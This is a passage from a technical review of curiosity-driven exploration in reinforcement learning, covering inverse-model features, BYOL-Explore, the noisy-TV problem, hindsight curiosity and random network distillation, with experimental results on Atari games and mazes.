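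The same problem affects the car driven by someone else. Pathak and colleagues want the features to include it because it can hit the agent. But seeing the car approach doesn't help predict which button the agent just pressed, so the inverse loss doesn't directly train the features to represent it. Burda and colleagues likewise object that inverse features may omit important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

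Ivashkov and colleagues tested what such features contain, using images of coloured dots on a white background. When the actions moved a single dot in two dimensions, nearly all the variation in a 64-number feature vector lay along two directions. When they added a second dot that moved randomly, the features still varied only along the two controllable directions. So the filtering works, at least in a very simple world. But it would also remove a dot that was hunting the agent, if that dot's position did not help to identify the action.

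Inverse features can even lose things the agent controls if the model learns them by guessing only the latest action, as Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022) point out in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*. For example, an agent in a ring of six rooms might be able to go clockwise, go anticlockwise or stay. If the rooms are labelled 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, opposite rooms share a label, but the labels before and after a step still identify the action: 1 to 2 is clockwise, 1 to 3 is anticlockwise, and 1 to 1 is staying. The present label and the action also determine the next label.

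These three labels therefore minimize both of the ICM's losses, even though they don't distinguish a room from the one opposite. An agent that had learned three of the rooms would get no reward for discovering the other three. A real encoder might well keep more detail, but neither loss requires it to.

Lamb and colleagues address this by giving the inverse model two observations several steps apart and training it to predict the first action taken between them. In the ring, this distinguishes staying in place from walking halfway round. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) proves that this method still fails in some worlds, including those with periodic dynamics, and adds a forward-prediction loss to fix it.

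### Four feature spaces in 54 environments

Burda and colleagues ran the first large study of whether these losses matter in practice. They trained agents on prediction error alone in 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robotics tasks, two-player *Pong* and two 3-D mazes. They used game scores only to evaluate the agents.

They also withheld the signal that an episode has ended, because it can reveal the goal. In *Breakout*, for example, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough for an agent to learn to score highly. Without the signal, losing the last life only returns the agent to the opening screen.

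"Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning" judges each feature space by three criteria. Compact features are few and leave out irrelevant detail. Sufficient features contain everything important. Stable features do not change during training, which matters because a change in the features alters the rewards even when the agent has learned nothing new about the world.

| Feature space | Where φ comes from | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
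|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | the image itself | no | yes | yes |
| Random features | a network frozen at its random starting weights | maybe | maybe | yes |
| Autoencoder features | a network trained to compress images and reconstruct them | yes | yes | no |
| Inverse features | an encoder trained to identify the action, as in the ICM | yes | maybe | no |

No feature space is certain to meet all three criteria. Burda and colleagues compared all four on eight Atari games and *Super Mario Bros.*, and pixels did badly in every game. Autoencoder features did no better than random or inverse features and were somewhat unstable, so the full Atari comparison used only random and inverse features.

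Agents with inverse features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Over most of training, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Inverse features beat random features in 55% of the games, or about 26 of 48. If each game were decided by a fair coin flip, inverse features would win at least that many about a third of the time. The study gives strong evidence that prediction error leads to better scores than random play in most Atari games, but almost no evidence that inverse features work better than random ones.

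Burda and colleagues suggest that an untrained network does so well because freezing it gives the forward model a fixed target, and because Atari images are simple enough for random features to preserve the important information. They expected learned features to do better than random ones in visually more complex environments.

Burda and colleagues' transfer experiment in *Super Mario Bros.* supports the same conclusion. Agents trained on Level 1-1 and then on another level, with curiosity as their only reward throughout. Earlier training helped with both kinds of features on Level 1-2, which the paper describes as having the same daytime colours as Level 1-1. It helped only with inverse features on Level 1-3, which the paper describes as a night level. Pathak and colleagues describe the levels the other way round, with Level 1-2 dark and Level 1-3 bright. Two pairs of levels from one game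 are thin evidence, and Burda and colleagues themselves call for more.

The learning algorithm and the amount of training seem to matter at least as much as the features. With random features and 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the curious agent reached 11 different levels, while Pathak and colleagues' agent had stopped at the first pit. Burda and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better policy-learning algorithm and a hundred times more training.

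In one of the 3-D mazes, agents received an extrinsic reward for reaching the last of nine rooms. Agents without curiosity never reached it, while agents with curiosity usually learned to reach it every time. Adding a television with random channels drastically slowed their learning.

### BYOL-Explore

An ICM needs a side task to produce its features. *BYOL-Explore* (Guo, Thakoor and colleagues, 2022) removed the side task and used a single prediction loss to train the features and the world model and to compute the curiosity reward. The name comes from "bootstrap your own latent", an image-recognition method in which a network learns to predict the output of an older copy of itself.

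An encoder turns each observation into features, and a recurrent network, one that carries a memory from step to step, summarizes the history so far. From this summary and the actions that follow, the model predicts the features of the next several observations, up to eight steps ahead on Atari. The targets for these predictions come from a second encoder, whose weights are a slow average of the first one's. After each training step, the second encoder keeps 99% of its old weights and takes 1% from the first. If g is the predicted feature vector and t is the target, the loss is

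‖ g/‖g‖ − t/‖t‖ ‖²

Dividing each vector by its length leaves only its direction, so the loss runs from 0 for the same direction to 4 for opposite ones. The intrinsic reward for reaching an observation is the sum of the losses of all earlier predictions about it. The agent divides this sum by a running standard deviation, subtracts a running average and sets negative results to zero, so only transitions with above-average prediction error are rewarded.

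The formula has nothing like the ICM's inverse model to stop the features from collapsing into identical ones. Guo and colleagues offer an intuition for why this collapse doesn't happen. The second encoder starts out random, so the first has to learn something about the world to predict its features. The second encoder is a slow average of the first, so it picks up what the first has learned and then provides better targets. Gradients do not flow into the targets, so the model cannot reduce its loss directly by making them easier to predict.

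Guo and colleagues added this reward to the game score in the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore. On average, their agent reached or came close to human level and scored higher than their own versions of the ICM and of random network distillation, which rewards errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network. A variant trained on longer sequences beat the human score in all ten games.

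Another test used eight first-person 3-D tasks in which an agent has to handle objects in the right order to get an apple. A single agent trained on all eight tasks together did well on five and exceeded human scores on four, while the ICM and random network distillation got no reward on most of the eight. Earlier agents had needed human demonstrations to make progress on these tasks.

In a control relevant to the good results from random features, Guo and colleagues froze the second encoder at its random starting weights. The agent then did much worse on the ten Atari games and poorly on the 3-D tasks overall, but it did as well as the full method on one task that mainly requires moving around a space. They argue that errors in predicting random features encourage an agent to go to new places, while most of the other tasks require it to pick up and use objects.

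This fits with Burda and colleagues' results, since many of their 48 games do not require difficult exploration. The comparison is not exact, because Guo and colleagues also gave their agents extrinsic reward. They limit their claim to environments with fairly deterministic dynamics, so noise remains an open problem for their method.

### Feature spaces in work from 2026

Agents that learn a world model already have a latent state, and recent work often computes the curiosity reward in that latent space. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), a study of fruit-fly behaviour, computes the ICM reward and several others from an encoder shared with the policy.

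*Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) uses autoencoder features for simulated robot arms. The baseline agent receives reward for images that its autoencoder reconstructs badly. Adding the world model's prediction error to that reward reduced the final reconstruction error on unseen images by 6.8%. Using the logarithm of the ratio of prediction error to its expected level for that situation increased the reduction to 14.5%. Both figures measure image reconstruction, which may improve without making the arm better at a task.

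*Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tests 24 intrinsic rewards in the same agent, DreamerV3, which learns a world model and trains its policy on sequences that model generates. Each agent first explored without a task, then kept its world model and stored experience and learned a task with a new policy. Keller and colleagues measured how much it outscored an agent trained from scratch, as a percentage of a fully trained agent's score.

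Prediction error measured directly in the world model's latent state gave an average gain of 17.7%. Measuring it in inverse features, which an extra network computes from that state, gave 12.8%. Contrastive features, which a network learns by matching states with ones that come later, gave 0.8%. The averages cover a simulated walker with joint sensors, the same walker with camera images, and the crafting game *Craftax*, each with three ways of training the world model's features.

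So a separate encoder for curiosity seems to add little once an agent has a good world model. Keller and colleagues caution that the methods also differ in their settings, so they can't attribute the gaps to the added complexity alone. The ranking also changes with the task. On the walker with joint sensors, the ICM reward saved more practice than any of the other 23 rewards.

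## The noisy-TV problem

The noisy-TV problem is that an agent rewarded for prediction error is drawn to noise it can never learn to predict. The name comes from a thought experiment in which a curious agent finds a television showing static and watches it forever. Schmidhuber had already described the same problem without the television example in 1991.

### What a perfect model still gets wrong

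Let p be the true probabilities of the next observation x′, given the state and action, and let q be the forward model's probabilities. The average surprisal splits into two parts:

E[−log q(x′)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, the average surprisal for an observer who knows p exactly. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal that comes from the model's mistakes, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the model makes a single prediction f, its squared error splits in the same way:

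E‖x′ − f‖² = Var(x′) + ‖E[x′] − f‖²

Training can reduce only the last term of each equation. With a perfect model, the expected surprisal therefore equals the entropy of the transition, as Burda and colleagues point out, and the expected squared error equals its variance. An agent with nothing left to learn will choose whichever policy leads to the most entropy or variance.

In room B of the four-room example, the squared error therefore stays at 1 even with the best prediction, which is 0. A model that outputs probabilities does best by giving each outcome a probability of one half, and its surprisal is then 0.69 nats, or one bit, per visit. With squared error as the reward and γ = 0.99, staying in room B forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Room C also gives 1 on the first visit, but only 0.99 on the next and less each time after that, so an agent planning with these figures would never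 enter it twice.

An agent rewarded for surprisal and an agent rewarded for squared error can prefer different sources of noise. Suppose another room shows 1,000 on one visit in a thousand and 0 on all others. Its variance is 999, so an agent rewarded for squared error would value it almost a thousand times as much as room B. Its entropy is only about 0.011 bits, so an agent rewarded for surprisal would value it about 1% as much as room B.

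### Four sources of error

Randomness is only one reason why a forward model can keep making errors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues, in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, list four:

| Source of error | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | room C on the first visits | more visits |
| Randomness | room B | nothing |
| A model that cannot fit, or that lacks necessary information | a pattern that depends on something out of view | a larger model, a memory or better sensors |
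| Failed optimisation | a pattern the model could represent but training does not find | better training |

Prediction error is useful for exploration only because of the errors that come from too little data. The agent observes only the total.

The other three sources do the most harm when they are unevenly spread. In *Curiosity in Hindsight*, Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) argue that a model too weak to predict its world accurately creates a trap if it fails around particular objects, but not if it fails equally everywhere. An error of the same size at every step adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it gives the agent no reason to prefer one place to another.

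### Where noise begins

By that argument, noise that is always on should not change which policy ranks highest, provided the agent never reaches the end of an episode. The flickering screen in the previous section adds about 17.6 to the reward at every step. With γ = 0.99, this adds about 1,760 to every return, while picking up the key adds 10 once, so the policy that reaches the key still ranks higher. If the agent can reach the end of an episode, the flicker also rewards it for staying alive, which can change the ranking. Even without that effect, a learning agent has to estimate returns from samples, and a difference of 10 is easy to miss among totals of about 1,760.

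Noise that the agent can trigger is a worse problem, because the agent's choices determine how much noise it gets. The ICM's inverse features filter out leaves moving in a breeze, but they help little with this kind of noise. The encoder has to tell channels apart to infer from two images that the agent changed the channel. Its features therefore encode which channel is showing, and the forward model can't predict that.

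How a bunch of keys lands when thrown on a desk is predictable in principle, like a coin toss. But it depends on differences in the throw too small for any camera on the agent to record, and few models could use them anyway. The error falls under the third source in the table but looks exactly like noise, so an agent rewarded for error would keep throwing the keys.

Pseudo-random numbers are harder to classify. Suppose a program generates the signs in room B by multiplying its last number by a constant, adding another constant and keeping the remainder after division by 2^32. If both constants are odd, the numbers alternate between odd and even. If the room shows +1 for odd and −1 for even, a model with memory of the last visit can soon predict every sign, while the memoryless forward model in the four-room example keeps an error of 1. If the sign instead depends on whether the number is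 above or below 2^31, an ordinary neural network may never learn the rule. Cryptographers design generators whose output should be indistinguishable from coin flips by any feasible computation. In all three cases, the next sign has zero entropy for anyone who knows the program and its current number. An agent can't tell from a finite record of errors whether it faces noise or a rule it has not yet found.

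The alternating signs are also a case of hidden state, in which the missing information exists but is not in the current observation. Memory helps if the agent has seen the information before, but it may not help with other agents, whose intentions it never observes directly. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, imagine a curious warehouse robot that gets distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand.

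### Traps in mazes and games

Burda and colleagues did not notice agents getting trapped in the games of their large-scale study, so they tested for the problem by putting a television in the nine-room Unity maze they had built, described in the previous section. An extra action let the agent switch to a random channel. The television drastically slowed learning with both inverse and random features. With long enough training, the agent still learned to reach the goal consistently in some runs, perhaps because it also had an extrinsic reward to find.

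The noisy-TV problem arose unintentionally in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Atari games are almost entirely deterministic, so an agent could succeed by memorizing a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, researchers use sticky actions, which give the game a fixed probability at each step of repeating the agent's last action instead of the one it chose. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* describes an agent rewarded for forward-model error that ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. With sticky actions, the model cannot predict whether an agent close to the boundary will cross it on the next step.

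This agent averaged 400 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* at the end of training. The same learning algorithm without an exploration bonus averaged 2,497, so the bonus hurt performance in this game. In *Venture*, however, the bonus raised the average from 0 to 1,712. An agent with the same design but a deterministic prediction target, the subject of the next section, averaged 8,152 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

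The two-room oscillation shows that sticky actions can trap an agent, although Mavor-Parker and colleagues say they cannot, because the randomness does not depend on the agent's policy. The probability of a repeat is the same everywhere, but its effect depends on where the agent is. If a repeat has probability 0.1 and decides which of two outcomes occurs, the variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 times the squared distance between them. In the middle of a room, the outcomes differ by a small shift of the figure, but at the boundary they differ by nearly the whole screen. The agent also controls how often a repeat matters, since a repeat changes nothing if the agent has chosen the same action again.

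Another natural trap is in *Bank Heist*, where the player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks. The banks reappear in random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. Mavor-Parker and colleagues noticed the trap in published videos of an ICM agent, which kept driving in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. An earlier version of their paper, *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (2021), reports that the trapped agent scored well because new banks sometimes appeared on top of the car. The agent covered less of the maze as its score rose, so game scores are a poor measure of exploration in *Bank Heist*.

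### Subtracting the noise

Some methods avoid the problem by rewarding something other than prediction error, such as the model's improvement or the disagreement between several models' average predictions. Two others keep prediction error as the reward and try to remove the part due to noise.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict both the next observation and how far off that prediction will be. For a single number s′, the network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and its loss is

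(s′ − μ)²/σ² + λ·log σ²

Predicting a large variance reduces the penalty for an error, and the logarithm stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. The intrinsic reward is

r_int = (s′ − μ)² − η·σ²

summed over all the numbers in the observation. The weight η sets how much of the predicted variance to subtract. If the average squared error is e, the loss is smallest at σ² = e/λ, so the average reward from pure noise is e(1 − η/λ). With η = λ = 1, this is zero, and room B no longer pays.

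In *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*, Mavor-Parker and colleagues added an action that replaced the next game frame with random photographs. Their agent, which predicted raw pixels, explored far better than an ordinary pixel-based agent and also beat the ICM. Without the photographs, it did about as well as the ordinary pixel-based agent and worse than the ICM. In a small grid world where one action scrambled half of the observation, their agent explored almost as well with the noise as without it. These results are averages over five runs, and the tests cover only random, vivid noise under the agent's control, which is the kind that makes other methods fail.

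The method is sensitive to tuning. In a test on the grid world with η = 1 and the noise available, the agent found 92 new states with λ = 0.1 but only 3 with λ = 10, where the formula leaves 90% of the reward from noise. With λ = 1 it found 5, although under the formula noise should then give no reward. One likely reason is that Mavor-Parker and colleagues set negative rewards to zero in this world, which gives a reward that fluctuates around zero a positive average.

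A more basic problem is that the method assumes the predicted variance measures only noise. The loss fits σ² to the remaining error, whatever its source. This helps with the bunch of keys, because the network learns to predict large errors there and the reward disappears. But the network also learns to predict errors in places where the agent could still learn.

A simple version in the four rooms shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the variance estimate for each room starts at 0 and, like the predictions, moves 0.5% of the way towards the latest squared error on each visit, with η = 1. In room B, the reward now fades to 0.61 after 100 visits and 0.22 after 300. In room C, it reaches zero after about 140 visits, when a quarter of the original error remains, and then turns negative. The estimate averages past errors, so it is too high when errors are falling, and the agent stops visiting room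 C because its predictions there have been improving. A neural network won't follow these numbers exactly, since it also generalizes between places, but it has no separate measure of noise either.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee a clean separation and that predicted variances may be unreliable in unfamiliar territory. This is a problem for a curiosity reward, because overestimating the variance there would discourage the agent from entering new places.

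### Curiosity in hindsight

Jarrett and colleagues start with the example of a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die showed a number from one to five. This fully explains the loss, so more bets would teach them nothing about the game. Someone who didn't know the rules could not make this inference and would still have something to learn. The researchers' method therefore rewards the agent for outcomes that its model cannot explain even in hindsight.

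Any random transition from state x to state x′ under action a can be written as x′ = f(x, a, z), where f is a fixed rule and z stands for everything random that happened. The agent never observes z, so a generator network produces a substitute for it from x, a and x′. A reconstructor network then has to recover x′ from x, a and the substitute.

The generator could cheat by copying the whole outcome into z. The reconstructor would then make no errors from the start, and the agent would have no reason to explore. To prevent this, Jarrett and colleagues require z to carry no information about the state or the action. The full reward is

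r_int = ‖x′ − f(x, a, z)‖²/c + log[p(z | x, a)/p(z)]

averaged over outcomes, where the constant c sets the balance between the terms. The last term averages zero when z is independent of the state and action. A third network, the critic, estimates it by learning to match each z with the state and action it came from.

The reward behaves as desired in both rooms. In room B, z can be the random sign, which reveals nothing about the door the agent chose. The reconstructor learns that room B shows whatever sign z contains, and the reward disappears. In room C, z cannot contain the pattern of lights, because that would reveal that the agent had chosen room C. The reconstructor has to learn the pattern from the choice of door, and the agent receives reward until the reconstructor has learned it.

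Jarrett and colleagues prove that, for small enough c, this hindsight reward is at least as large as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the world and the agent's model. Ordinary surprisal has that property too, but the hindsight reward also falls to zero once the networks are optimal, even in a random world.

They added hindsight to BYOL-Explore, whose authors had limited their claims to fairly deterministic worlds, and tested both versions in a maze with several kinds of noise:

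- When blocks in the maze moved at random, plain BYOL-Explore got little further than the first two of four checkpoints.
- When a layer of random pixels covered a quarter of the frames, whatever the agent did, it did even worse. Noise that is always on can evidently do harm in practice.
- When the pixels appeared only if the agent chose to do nothing, it chose to do nothing endlessly.

The hindsight version explored the whole maze in all three cases. In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no game reward, plain BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version found most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two found about the same number of rooms, so hindsight did little harm when there was no noise to remove. These experiments had three runs each. Hindsight also improved scores in most of the ten Atari games that are hardest to explore, but with only one run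 per game. Jarrett and colleagues report much higher scores in *Bank Heist* too, but this is weaker evidence because a trapped agent can also score well there.

The proof that the reward vanishes assumes that the networks can represent the world's randomness exactly. If z has too few dimensions, some noise stays in the error and can still trap the agent. Jarrett and colleagues used 256 dimensions in every experiment without tuning that number, and warn that a much larger z may be harder to keep independent of the state and action. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the reconstruction error became very small but never reached zero, and some information about the state leaked into z.

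The critic is the other weak point, because z can still have dependencies that the critic fails to detect. Suppose the signs in room B follow a rule that an agent with a memory could learn. A good critic would detect that z depends on what the agent remembers, and the agent would keep its reward until it had learned the rule. If the critic doesn't detect this, the generator can pass the sign through z, and the agent gets no reward for learning the rule.

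## Random network distillation

In random network distillation (RND), the agent predicts the output of a neural network whose weights are random and never change, instead of predicting the next observation. The reward is still the prediction error. Burda and colleagues introduced the method in 2018, and it remains a standard exploration bonus.

### The algorithm

RND uses two networks. The target network f starts with random weights and keeps them. It turns an observation x into a list of k numbers. The predictor f̂ receives the same observation and learns to output the same numbers. The intrinsic reward for reaching x is the squared difference between the two lists:

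r_int = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

If the target outputs (0.3, −1.2) for a screen and the predictor outputs (0.1, −0.2), the reward is the squared error, 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.04. Training adjusts the predictor to reduce this error on screens the agent has seen. "Distillation" usually means training one network to imitate another.

The target's outputs have no meaning in the game. Predicting them is useful because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error suggests that the agent has seen few similar screens.

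RND has no forward model. Neither network receives the action or the previous observation, so the reward measures how unfamiliar an observation is, regardless of what led to it. If a trapdoor unexpectedly dropped the agent into a familiar room, a forward model would make a large prediction error, but RND would give almost no reward.

### Which errors remain

RND aims to remove two of the four sources of error in the previous section. The first is randomness. The target always gives the same output for the same observation, so there is a single right answer to learn. At the room boundary that trapped the forward-model agent in *Montezuma's Revenge*, both screens soon become familiar, and the reward for each fades.

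RND also avoids prediction errors caused by missing information or by a model that cannot fit the target. The predictor receives the same input as the target, and if it has the same architecture, some setting of its weights reproduces the target exactly. Errors from too little data remain, as intended, but so do errors from failed optimisation, because training may not find those weights.

In the four-room example, suppose the predictor's squared error starts at 1 for every observation, and each time an observation occurs the predictor moves 0.5% of the way towards the target's output. In rooms A and C, where the observation never changes, the reward falls to 0.37 after 100 visits and 0.05 after 300. Room B shows two observations, each about half the time, so its reward falls more slowly, to 0.61 and then 0.22. The reward from the noise does eventually fade, but room A now gives as much reward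 as room C, although the agent has nothing to learn in room A. In this respect RND behaves more like a visit count than like forward-model error.

As with forward-model error, the agent enters the pit in room D only by a random step.

### Handwritten digits and random ensembles

Burda and colleagues first tested the idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but keeping the total number of images fixed. The zeros stood for states an agent has visited often, and the other digit for states it has rarely seen. The predictor's error on new images of the other digit fell steadily as the number of training examples of that digit rose, as a measure of novelty should.

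*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* also offers a theoretical reason for using distillation error as an exploration bonus, based on the ensembles in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Each member of such an ensemble adds a trainable network to a fixed random one, and training fits the sum to the data. The members' predictions agree where there is data and differ elsewhere because their random networks differ, so the spread of the predictions measures epistemic uncertainty.

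If every label in the data is zero, the trainable network has to learn the negative of the random one, which is the RND task with the sign reversed. Each of RND's k outputs therefore acts as one member of an ensemble, and the average squared error estimates the ensemble's variance.

In infinitely wide networks, the variance of an ensemble depends on which inputs it has trained on but not on their labels, so an ensemble trained to predict zero is exactly as uncertain as one trained on a real task with the same inputs. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that, for these networks, half the expected RND error equals this variance. They also construct a different target for which the errors are distributed like the uncertainty of an exact Bayesian calculation.

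In a small numerical test, the gap between RND errors and ensemble variances shrank sharply as the networks got wider. But unlike real networks, infinitely wide ones do not learn features, and Zanger and colleagues leave open how the errors and variances are related at finite width.

### Making it work in practice

The target network can't adapt to the scale of its inputs, so observations need rescaling. If most pixels hardly vary, the network's outputs hardly vary either and carry little information. Burda and colleagues subtract each pixel's running average, divide by its running standard deviation, and clip the result to between −5 and 5. For example, if a pixel with a standard deviation of 0.02 rises 0.2 above its average, its normalized value is 10, which is clipped to 5. They get initial values for the averages and standard deviations by running a randomly acting agent before training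 begins.

The size of the prediction error varies between games and over time. The method therefore divides the intrinsic reward by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns, so that one weight β can work for many games.

Burda and colleagues also let intrinsic returns continue from one game into the next. They imagine a player trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach a suspected secret room. If her future curiosity reward dropped to zero at "game over", she would be too cautious to try, even though the only real consequence of dying is having to replay the familiar opening. Returns from the game's score should not carry over, because an agent could then collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

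One network then has to estimate two kinds of return. Since a return is a sum of rewards, it splits into an extrinsic and an intrinsic part, and the network can estimate each with its own output, or value head:

V = V_ext + V_int

The extrinsic and intrinsic returns can also have different discount factors. The best setting used 0.999 for extrinsic rewards, which come from the game, and 0.99 for intrinsic rewards, which come from RND. A reward 500 steps away then keeps 61% of its value if it is extrinsic and less than 1% if it is intrinsic. Raising the extrinsic factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved scores, but raising the intrinsic factor as well reduced them. Separate value heads gave no benefit by themselves. When both returns ended with the game, a single head did slightly better than two.

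The bonus fades as the predictor trains, so the policy has to learn from it before it disappears. When Burda and colleagues increased the number of parallel games from 32 to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience to keep the bonus from fading faster.

OpenAI, where most of the team worked, says in its account of the method that such details determined whether an agent stayed stuck in the first room or could pass the first level. One bug made the returns from the game score continue past the end of a game. The team noticed it only because the value estimates looked suspiciously periodic.

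### Scores on six hard games

With no extrinsic reward, RND agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one run found 21. Agents explored more when their intrinsic returns continued past the end of a game instead of stopping there. The game score also rose, to a best of 6,700 in four of five runs, because agents need keys to reach new rooms and collecting keys earns points. The score later fell because repeating the same actions soon stopped earning intrinsic reward.

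Burda and colleagues then added the game score as extrinsic reward and compared average scores at the end of training. "No bonus" refers to the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained on extrinsic reward only.

| Game | RND | Forward-model error | No bonus | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,371 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
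| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,246 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |

RND clearly helped in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Private Eye* and *Venture*. It made little difference in *Gravitar* and *Solaris*, and in *Pitfall!* no agent found any positive reward. According to Burda and colleagues, RND's score of 8,152 in *Montezuma's Revenge* was the first above the human average without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. However, OpenAI notes that the method in an anonymous paper submitted at about the same time also exceeded that average.

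The comparison with forward-model error is the most informative because the two agents differed only in their prediction problem. It is strong evidence that the deterministic target matters in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

The bonus's effect on the average score of 8,152 is harder to separate from the effect of training scale. Most runs used about two billion frames, roughly a year of continuous play. With 1,024 parallel games and 16 billion frames, the average rose to 10,070. In a smaller but longer experiment, one of ten runs visited all 24 rooms and passed the first level, with a best score of 17,500.

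*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) gave several bonuses to the same learning agent, Rainbow, and trained it for 200 million frames. It used the RND bonus without the RND paper's other techniques. Under these conditions, the older pseudo-counts matched the newer bonuses and reached 5,000 points. So RND's advantage over counting in the original results probably came in large part from the rest of the training setup.

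### Keys and doors

The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* also shows a limitation of RND. The last room lies behind two locked doors. The level has six doors and four keys, and each key can open any door, but only once. To open the last two doors, an agent has to leave two easier doors shut, although opening them would give an immediate reward.

Burda and colleagues found that their agent got too little intrinsic reward for saving keys and only rarely found the right strategy by chance. They conclude that RND handles local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch or avoid an object, but not coordinating decisions over a long time. The agent estimates future bonuses only from experience, so a room it hasn't seen adds nothing to the estimated value of an unused key. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) classes RND as a "myopic" measure, one that doesn't explicitly account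 for uncertainty further along the agent's path.

### Could the predictor copy the target everywhere?

If the predictor matched the target on every possible input, nothing would look novel and the reward would vanish. Burda and colleagues raise this objection, noting that the target itself would be such a predictor. They reply that their MNIST test shows no sign of this happening with ordinary training.

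Later work found partial versions of the problem. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) reports that RND detects large changes in a state but barely responds to small ones, and that its signal disappears as the predictor adapts. In *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained RND on points arranged in a circle. The error was correctly low on the circle, but it was also low in the empty middle, where there was no training data.

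They explain this by splitting the target into patterns of variation, some smooth and some finely detailed. In a simplified model of training, the error left in pattern i on the training data is proportional to

(λ/(λ_i + λ))² · q_i

Here λ_i measures how easily the predictor learns the pattern, q_i is how strongly the target contains it, and λ is a small constant. Patterns that are easy to learn leave almost no error, while harder ones leave some only if the target contains them. A random network with the same architecture as the predictor tends to consist mostly of patterns the predictor finds easy to learn. Sharing an architecture therefore guarantees that the predictor can fit the target, but also makes the target easy to predict where there is no data.

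Jeong and colleagues replace the target network with waves, √2·cos(ω·x + b), where ω and b are random. A parameter α sets how quickly the waves vary. The correlation between the target's values at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/(2α²)). At a distance of 1, this is 0.61 for α = 1 but only 0.0003 for α = 0.25, so with a small α the predictor can't generalize much to points it wasn't trained on.

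In *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent kept improving after the agents with ordinary RND had levelled off. It also roughly matched or beat the others on most of the remaining games and robot tasks. These results are averages over five runs, with α and the bonus weight tuned on a validation grid, so part of the gain may come from tuning. RND can miss novelty, as the objection says, but it did not collapse completely in these experiments, as the objection would imply.

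### A screen that never repeats

OpenAI describes RND as "immune to the noisy-TV problem". This is plausible for a coin or a television with 20 channels, since the predictor can learn the target's output for each picture. But white noise almost never shows the same picture twice, so the agent keeps getting observations it has not seen before.

A deterministic target helps only if the predictor can generalize from old noise to new noise. In the version of room B with 100 random lights, a count-based bonus never faded. If RND's target were a weighted sum of the lights, the predictor could learn every weight from 100 independent patterns, and the reward would then be zero even for patterns the agent had never seen. A random neural network is much harder to infer from examples, so the reward can last for as long as anyone is likely to train the agent.

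In *Beyond Surprise*, Le, Do and colleagues (2023) tested RND in a 3-D maze. The agent had to find a red box, but at any time it could watch a television, which showed a fresh image of white noise. RND gave its highest rewards for the noise, above those for seeing the box. Over five runs, the RND agent did not beat an agent with no bonus, which scored about 0.85 out of 1 on average.

Le and colleagues add a memory that learns to reconstruct RND's errors and reward only the errors it reconstructs badly. This raised RND's result in the maze by about 25%, to 0.9. The memory reduced the reward for noise, but noise was still rewarded more than anything else in the maze.

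The remedy for copying can make this problem worse. Jeong and colleagues calculate how similar their wave target's outputs are for two views of the same place when q irrelevant numbers in the observation fluctuate with standard deviation σ. The average correlation is (1 + 2σ²/α²)^(−q/2). With ten such numbers and σ = α, it is 0.004, so the same place looks almost entirely new on each visit. A larger α would hide the noise, but also small differences that matter. They suggest using a separate α for the irrelevant numbers, which requires knowing which numbers are irrelevant.

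### Distributional RND and present uses

RND's error is also an imprecise measure of how often the agent has visited a state. Some states have larger errors than others before any training, and after long training the errors may not reflect visit counts. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with N fixed target networks. Each time a state occurs, the predictor trains towards the output of one of them, picked at random.

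After n visits, the best prediction f is the average of n random picks. Let μ be the average output of all the targets for that state and B the average of their squared outputs. The variance of a single pick is B − μ², so the expected value of f² is μ² + (B − μ²)/n. Rearranging this gives an estimate of the visit count:

(f² − μ²)/(B − μ²) ≈ 1/n

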